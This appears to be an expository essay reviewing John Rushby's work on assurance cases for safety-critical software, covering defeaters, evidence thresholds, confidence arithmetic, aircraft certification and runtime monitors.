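Rushby's main lesson still holds, since checking testability makes the tests much better at distinguishing correct systems from incorrect ones but hardly changes P(C|E). His verdict on testing without the check looks less secure, because such testing now scores 0.76, the same as his published figure for testing with the check.

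P(C|E) has little room to rise because, in the model, the system already has a 98.51% chance of being correct before anyone tests it. The change looks larger if we consider the probability that a system is incorrect despite passing, which falls from 0.51% to 0.15% in the published figures and from 0.21% to 0.09% in the recalculation. Part of this improvement comes from A screening out bad specifications before testing starts.

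Rushby says he "plucked from the air" the probabilities in this example, but the exercise can still show how his assumptions interact. For instance, someone could vary the quality of the oracle to see whether it matters more than running additional tests. In an earlier version of the net, Rushby found that A was useful only if it had a significant effect on the oracle.

But the exercise cannot show that checking testability works in real projects, because Rushby assumed that it does by making a correct oracle more likely when A is high. His 2017 chapter overstates what such nets can show when it suggests that exploring them can "confirm" the value of this check. To find out whether the check works, someone would have to compare how often oracles turn out to be faulty in projects with and without it.

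### Too little evidence, or the wrong evidence

The indefeasibility criterion also requires considering whether anything could undermine the evidence itself. More testing could always reveal a fault. If that possibility were enough to defeat a case, no case that relied on testing could be indefeasible. In the 2020 paper, Rushby avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of defeat.

*Graduated* defeat comes from having too little evidence, such as too few tests or too few hours of review. Developers can decide how much testing or review to do, and they have done enough when the evidence reaches the threshold. They can also make up for a weakness in one kind of evidence with another. For example, tests can check many interesting properties but only on a limited number of runs, while static analysis can cover every run but only for a limited range of properties.

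In *noetic* defeat, something wrong or missing undermines the whole basis of the evidence. The engineers may have tested the wrong software, their oracle may be faulty, or the theorem prover behind a formal verification may be unsound. Rushby requires developers to eliminate these defeaters by finding additional evidence that rules them out or by restricting the claim.

A wartime story in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report illustrates noetic defeat, although they use it to make a different point. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that the engines needed the armour, because planes with heavy engine damage were not coming back. Counting holes in more returning planes would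 only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

As with reasoning steps, the judge can look for defeaters by imagining a system that violates the subclaim but still gets past the evidence. In Rushby's July 2015 report, the example is code that fails only on runs much longer than any in the tests. The developers might respond with formal verification, which can cover runs of any length but could cost too much. Static analysis might be cheaper, although it would not check everything the requirements ask for. Or they might argue that the software repeats a short cycle and stores nothing from one cycle to the next, so testing longer runs would add no new information.

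The distinction between the two kinds of defeat is useful but less sharp than it sounds. A faulty oracle is one of Rushby's main examples of noetic defeat, and he says that tests have no evidential value if the oracle could be faulty. Yet in his own belief net he assigns the oracle a probability of being faulty, and the tests still provide some evidence. Developers can make this probability very small but not zero. "Eliminate" must therefore mean something like "reduce until nobody has a credible reason to worry", which is itself a threshold. Noetic defeat is still distinct because a single fault can undermine all the tests at once, so developers have to investigate the oracle and not just run more tests.

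### Who sets the threshold?

Regulators, insurers and other interested parties usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and Rushby wants the assurance to match. Standards writers then turn this into requirements for particular evidence. For Level A aircraft software, for example, developers must achieve MC/DC test coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Where no standard settles the matter, Rushby expects skilled people to use their judgment, which they can sharpen by experimenting with belief nets. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any numerical score a rigid criterion. In their 2025 report, they describe the threshold as a balance between cost and confidence that is often informal, "if stated at all".

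Rushby is unsure whether every evidential step in a case should have the same threshold. In 2017 he notes that some subclaims seem more important than others, but that it seems wrong to justify some less well, because a single false subclaim is enough to defeat the claim it supports. In 2020 he allows the threshold to differ between claims.

These positions are compatible if the threshold applies to a confirmation measure. Suppose we want to be 99% sure of each subclaim. If we start at 50%, we need evidence that is 99 times as likely if the subclaim is true as if it is false, which gives a Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of 0.98. If we start at 98.51%, as in the testing example, the evidence needs to be only 1.5 times as likely, which gives a measure of 0.20. Reaching the same confidence in each subclaim therefore requires different thresholds, and choosing them requires estimating the prior probabilities,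 which Rushby had hoped to avoid.

Rushby gives no formula for converting the accident rate a regulator will accept into the weight of evidence a particular subclaim needs. If the kind of evidence is familiar, the judge can rely on the record of earlier systems that met the same threshold. A new kind of evidence has no such record, so the judge has to decide whether the developers' written reasons for thinking they have enough are convincing.

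## Reviewing the case and deciding whether to accept it

The people who write an assurance case want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find what is wrong with it. Rushby calls *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for information that supports a hypothesis rather than information that would refute it, the main objection to assurance cases. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. This is why the last condition in Rushby's full definition of a sound case is that the judge's verdicts must survive challenge by other people.

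### What a second reader finds

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, two of Greenwell, Knight and colleagues independently read three published safety cases. They found 29 fallacies in a preliminary case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical space between them, 14 in a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

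The vertical-separation case included the claim that there was enough direct evidence for the design of the flight crews' training. Only one of the four premises concerned this evidence, and the others were only that various parts of the training had been specified. The whole-airspace case inferred the safety of the whole from the safety of each region, but left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to the next.

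One reader flagged 15 fallacies in the vertical-separation case and the other flagged 18, but they agreed on only 4. Part of the difference arose because one reader stopped marking an error that kept recurring. But each reader also found two ambiguous passages that the other did not. This supports Rushby's advice to use several reviewers with different points of view.

### Reviewing by defeaters

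Rushby organises the review as a search for defeaters, in which reviewers keep asking "what if this happens?" or "what if that is not true?" The philosopher John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* defeaters, which contradict a claim, from *undercutting* defeaters, which give reason to doubt that the claim follows from its support. Later writers added *undermining* defeaters, which give reason to doubt the support itself.

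Rushby illustrates these with the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. A reviewer who owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown" objects that not all men are mortal, and the developer replies that James Brown is dead. Another reviewer refuses to accept the claim without evidence. The developer might then define "mortal" as living no more than 200 years and cite records of human lifespans. A third reviewer asks whether Socrates was a real person. In 2015 Rushby thought the classification added little to human review, but by 2020 he thought it could guide a systematic review.

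Developers respond to a challenge by changing the case or by showing that the challenge fails. Rushby wants the case to record both the challenge and the response for later reviewers. The radioactive waste case lacked such a record. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the case did not mention any that the panel had rejected. Greenwell and colleagues wanted it to list some of these with the reasons for rejecting them, since a critic could otherwise suspect that the panel had dismissed an important one.

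Some software for recording disputes can add up the arguments on each side and accept a claim if the arguments for it weigh more. Rushby considers this too weak for a finished assurance case, where every defeater must itself be defeated.

### Nuisance objections and scores

If every objection must be answered, developers might pad the case with answers to implausible ones, and reviewers might keep inventing more. Rushby expects managers to screen proposed defeaters for relevance before anyone acts on them. He also thinks his reply about cost applies to nuisance objections, since a nearly finished case already records the answers. This works for objections that resemble ones already answered, but someone has to spend time on a new, far-fetched objection before anyone can call it a nuisance.

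Goodenough and colleagues proposed using defeaters to score a case. They drew on Francis Bacon's 1620 idea that a theory becomes more credible as we eliminate reasons for doubting it. Their "Baconian probability" is the number of defeaters a case has withstood divided by the number considered. Rushby objects that this score does not obey the laws of probability and is easy to inflate. A case that has withstood 8 out of 10 defeaters scores 0.8, but if someone adds 90 trivial variations and answers them all, the score rises to 0.98. The score would also be useless for comparing cases that meet Rushby's criterion, since they would all score 1 however many defeaters reviewers had raised.

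Goodenough and colleagues also proposed *eliminative argumentation*, in which developers argue directly from the ways the system could fail and the reasons it won't. Charles Haddon-Cave had recommended something similar after investigating the mid-air explosion of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that killed everyone on board. He found that safety cases often provided only "paper safety", and he wanted to rename them "risk cases". Rushby sympathises but would not make defeaters the main focus, because the most telling objections are about how the system is meant to work, and reviewers need a positive argument to understand that. He adds that we have no way to know when a list of defeaters is complete. His own criterion has the same difficulty, since reviewers who use a positive argument to look for defeaters still can't know when they have found them all.

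### Templates

Rushby's largest concern is that few people may review a one-off case. Committees scrutinize a standard such as DO-178C intensely, whereas perhaps only the developers and the regulator will ever read a case written for a single system. In his 2017 slides, *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby gives his personal opinion that such cases are likely to be unreliable.

Rushby recommends rewriting the standards as assurance case templates, which developers would then adapt to their own systems. Many people could examine the template's argument, and experience with it would accumulate from one system to the next. But developers would lose some of the freedom to fit the argument to an unusual system, which was one of the attractions of assurance cases. Reviewers would still have to check that the template suited each system.

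### How doubts combine

Even after a successful review, some doubt remains about each subclaim that rests on evidence. If every reasoning step is deductive, the top claim can be false only if at least one of these subclaims is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the individual doubts, where the doubt about a subclaim is one minus our confidence in it. If the subclaims are independent, we can instead multiply the confidences. Rushby gives these examples:

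| Confidence in the subclaims | Top claim, adding doubts | Top claim, multiplying |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten at 0.99 | at least 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0.99 and one at 0.5 | at least 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ten at 0.95 | at least 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A hundred at 0.99 | at least 0 | 0.37 |

He takes the second and third rows to suggest that developers who want a cheaper case should weaken all the evidence a little rather than some of it a lot. But the total doubt matters much more than how developers spread it. The rows are not a fair comparison, because the single large reduction adds 0.49 of doubt and the ten small ones add only 0.40. If the one weak subclaim had a confidence of 0.59, adding doubts would give 0.50, as in the third row, and multiplying confidences would give 0.54, compared with 0.60 in that row.

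Confirmation measures, which Rushby prefers for weighing evidence, are harder to combine. Suppose someone draws a card and tells us that it is an ace. This supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, because it raises the probability from 1/52 to 1/4. Yet it doesn't support the claim that the card is red, which still has a probability of 1/2, even though the ace of hearts is red. Rushby replies that "ace of hearts" is two claims, and that a judge applying the indefeasibility criterion would have demanded evidence for "hearts" as well.

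Other researchers have proposed more elaborate methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian belief nets, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, which separate uncertainty from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then vary it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. They found implausible answers for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test. Rushby later stated that all twelve can give implausible results, which goes slightly further than their findings.

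A common problem was that a method could hide missing evidence. With a simple average, for example, a case that dealt perfectly with 20 hazards and had no evidence about a 21st would still score 95%. Only two of the proposals came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment on 31 Master's students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend such methods for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until there was better evidence that they worked.

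Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use, since both give very low confidence figures and largely ignore the structure of the argument. Their newer method allows confidence to rise when several subclaims address the same concerns in different ways. They still see dangers both in using numbers and in avoiding them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers worried about how the shuttle's O-rings would behave in the cold.

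### Systems that pose less risk

It isn't practical for developers to build the strongest possible case for every system, and standards allow for this. DO-178C, for example, has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. When less is at stake, Rushby allows developers to lower the thresholds for evidence, for instance by running fewer tests, because the argument remains valid and only our confidence in its premises falls. He does not allow them to drop a subclaim that a reasoning step needs, because the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the claim. The case would then have a gap, however little harm the system could do.

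Developers can remove a subclaim if they also remove the evidence that made it necessary. If they give up static analysis, for example, they no longer have to show that the analysis tool is sound. They can also restructure the argument. At the higher levels of DO-178C, low-level requirements come between the high-level requirements and the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so its argument takes one large step instead of smaller ones. This account does not fit everything in the standard. Michael Holloway of NASA has reconstructed the standard's implicit argument, and some of the differences he finds between levels involve confidence claims, which Rushby does not accept in reasoning steps.

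### From the case to the system

Someone who accepts a case believes that the system has no serious faults. What passengers care about is whether it will fail, and a faulty system may run for a long time without failing. Rushby connects the two with a model from Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo:

p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)^n

The symbols mean:

- n is the number of independent demands on the system, such as flights.
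- p_srv(n) is the probability that the system survives all n demands without failing.
- p_nf is the probability that the system is nonfaulty, which expresses our confidence in the case.
- p_F|f is the probability that the system fails on any one demand if it is faulty.

The first term covers a system without faults, which always survives. The second covers a faulty system that gets through all n demands anyway.

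Suppose p_nf is 0.9, p_F|f is 10^-6 and n is 100,000. A faulty system would survive with probability 0.905, so the overall probability of survival is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.905, or about 0.99. Over 100 million demands, a faulty system would almost certainly fail, and the overall probability would drop to 0.90. It can never drop below 0.90, because p_nf does not depend on n.

This floor matters for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises that catastrophic failures should not be expected "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type", which Rushby puts at 10^8 to 10^9 flights. It also mentions a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. If we assume that faulty software is certain to fail, the case would have to make us 99.9999999% sure that the software has no faults, which Rushby calls "completely implausible". It is much easier to believe that a good case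 could make us 90% sure.

But if regulators approved ten types of aircraft with this much confidence, they should expect one type to have faults. So they also need reason to think that a faulty aircraft would survive, and this has to come from operating experience without failures. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the most pessimistic prediction for a system that has already survived r demands. Rushby reports that it is "well above" the floor if r is more than a tenth of n. If p_nf is 0.9 and r is exactly a tenth of n, the prediction is about 0.93, so the risk of failure falls from 10% to 7%, a fairly modest gain. If r is half of n, the prediction is about 0.97.

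Flight tests might provide only 1,000 flights, far short of a tenth of 100 million. Rushby replies that regulators do not have to predict the whole life of an aircraft type when they first approve it. They need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, regulators can use that experience to predict the next six months with a larger fleet. If the total number of flights grows tenfold in each period, it rises from 1,000 to 100 million in five periods. When a fault appears, the authorities can order repairs or ground the fleet, as they grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems.

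Rushby believes this is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification has worked. The explanation is consistent with the record, but he devised it to explain that record, and it depends on a figure of 0.9 that nobody has measured.

### Where the 0.9 comes from

Rushby has no procedure for turning a sound case into a value for p_nf. A value of 0.9 could mean that, if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure, but Rushby admits that nobody can demonstrate this definitively. Adding up the doubts about each subclaim doesn't help much either, because a case with a hundred evidential subclaims would need 0.999 confidence in each to guarantee 0.9 overall.

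Rushby suggests supporting the figure with a separate assurance case about the methods, based largely on how earlier systems performed. This is another reason he prefers templates, because a one-off argument has no such history. In the 2017 chapter, he says the formula needs a judgment that faults are absent "rather than a number". In the 2020 paper, he concedes that the decision to accept a case is "a purely human judgment".

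### Systems that are hard to predict

All of this assumes that people can predict what the system and its surroundings will do. They largely can for airliners, partly because regulators insist on predictable designs. An aircraft may use as many as 30 separately certified control laws for different flight conditions, because regulators do not consider a single law that adapts itself predictable enough. Self-driving cars are harder to predict because their vision systems use machine learning, which makes it hard for engineers to see how they work, and because other road users behave unexpectedly.

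In his slides, Rushby decides to keep indefeasibility for such systems because it requires developers to try to think of everything, though he considers abandoning it and learning from crashes instead. The 2017 chapter also keeps indefeasibility but allows lower thresholds for the evidence.

Rushby's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. A future autopilot might offer to keep the aircraft level, using airspeed estimates from satellite positioning and recent readings. Nobody could guarantee that this would be safe, but Rushby thinks it is the best anyone could do. He would accept weaker evidence for such a system as long as its developers had still tried to consider everything that could go wrong.

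Rushby would also get much of the evidence by monitoring the system while it runs. For example, a car's position and a map might place a petrol station on the left and a mailbox on the right, and a monitor could check that the vision system reports both. Passing this check would show that the vision system is working to some extent, but the car could still miss a pedestrian.

A monitor can be simple enough to justify strong confidence that it has no faults. Bev Littlewood and Rushby showed that multiplying the main system's probability of failure on a demand by the probability that the monitor is faulty gives an upper bound on the chance that the main system fails and the monitor misses it. If the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 10% chance that the monitor is faulty, that bound is one in 10,000.

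Monitoring helps only if the monitor can check something relevant to safety. Keeping the indefeasibility criterion also helps less with these systems, because failing to think of a defeater is weaker evidence that none exists when nobody fully understands the system.

### What Assurance 2.0 changed

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since 2020, keeps indefeasibility and the separation of logic from evidence. They now describe an indefeasible case as one where no *credible* new information would change the assessment, which gives reviewers a reason to dismiss far-fetched objections. The judge first checks the logic and evidence, then considers possible defeaters, and finally estimates confidence numerically if that is useful.

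Developers can also include defeaters in the argument itself, and must resolve them before anyone calculates confidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters from practice, which could give reviewers a starting point.

The most important change is that some defeaters may remain. Rushby's 2020 paper required every defeater to be defeated, but Assurance 2.0 also lets the judge accept one as a "residual doubt" if the developers show that the risk is negligible. A static analysis tool might leave some minor warnings, for example. The judge would consider how many there are, how likely they are to indicate real faults and how serious those faults would be. The number matters because hundreds of warnings could add up to a significant risk even if each were negligible.
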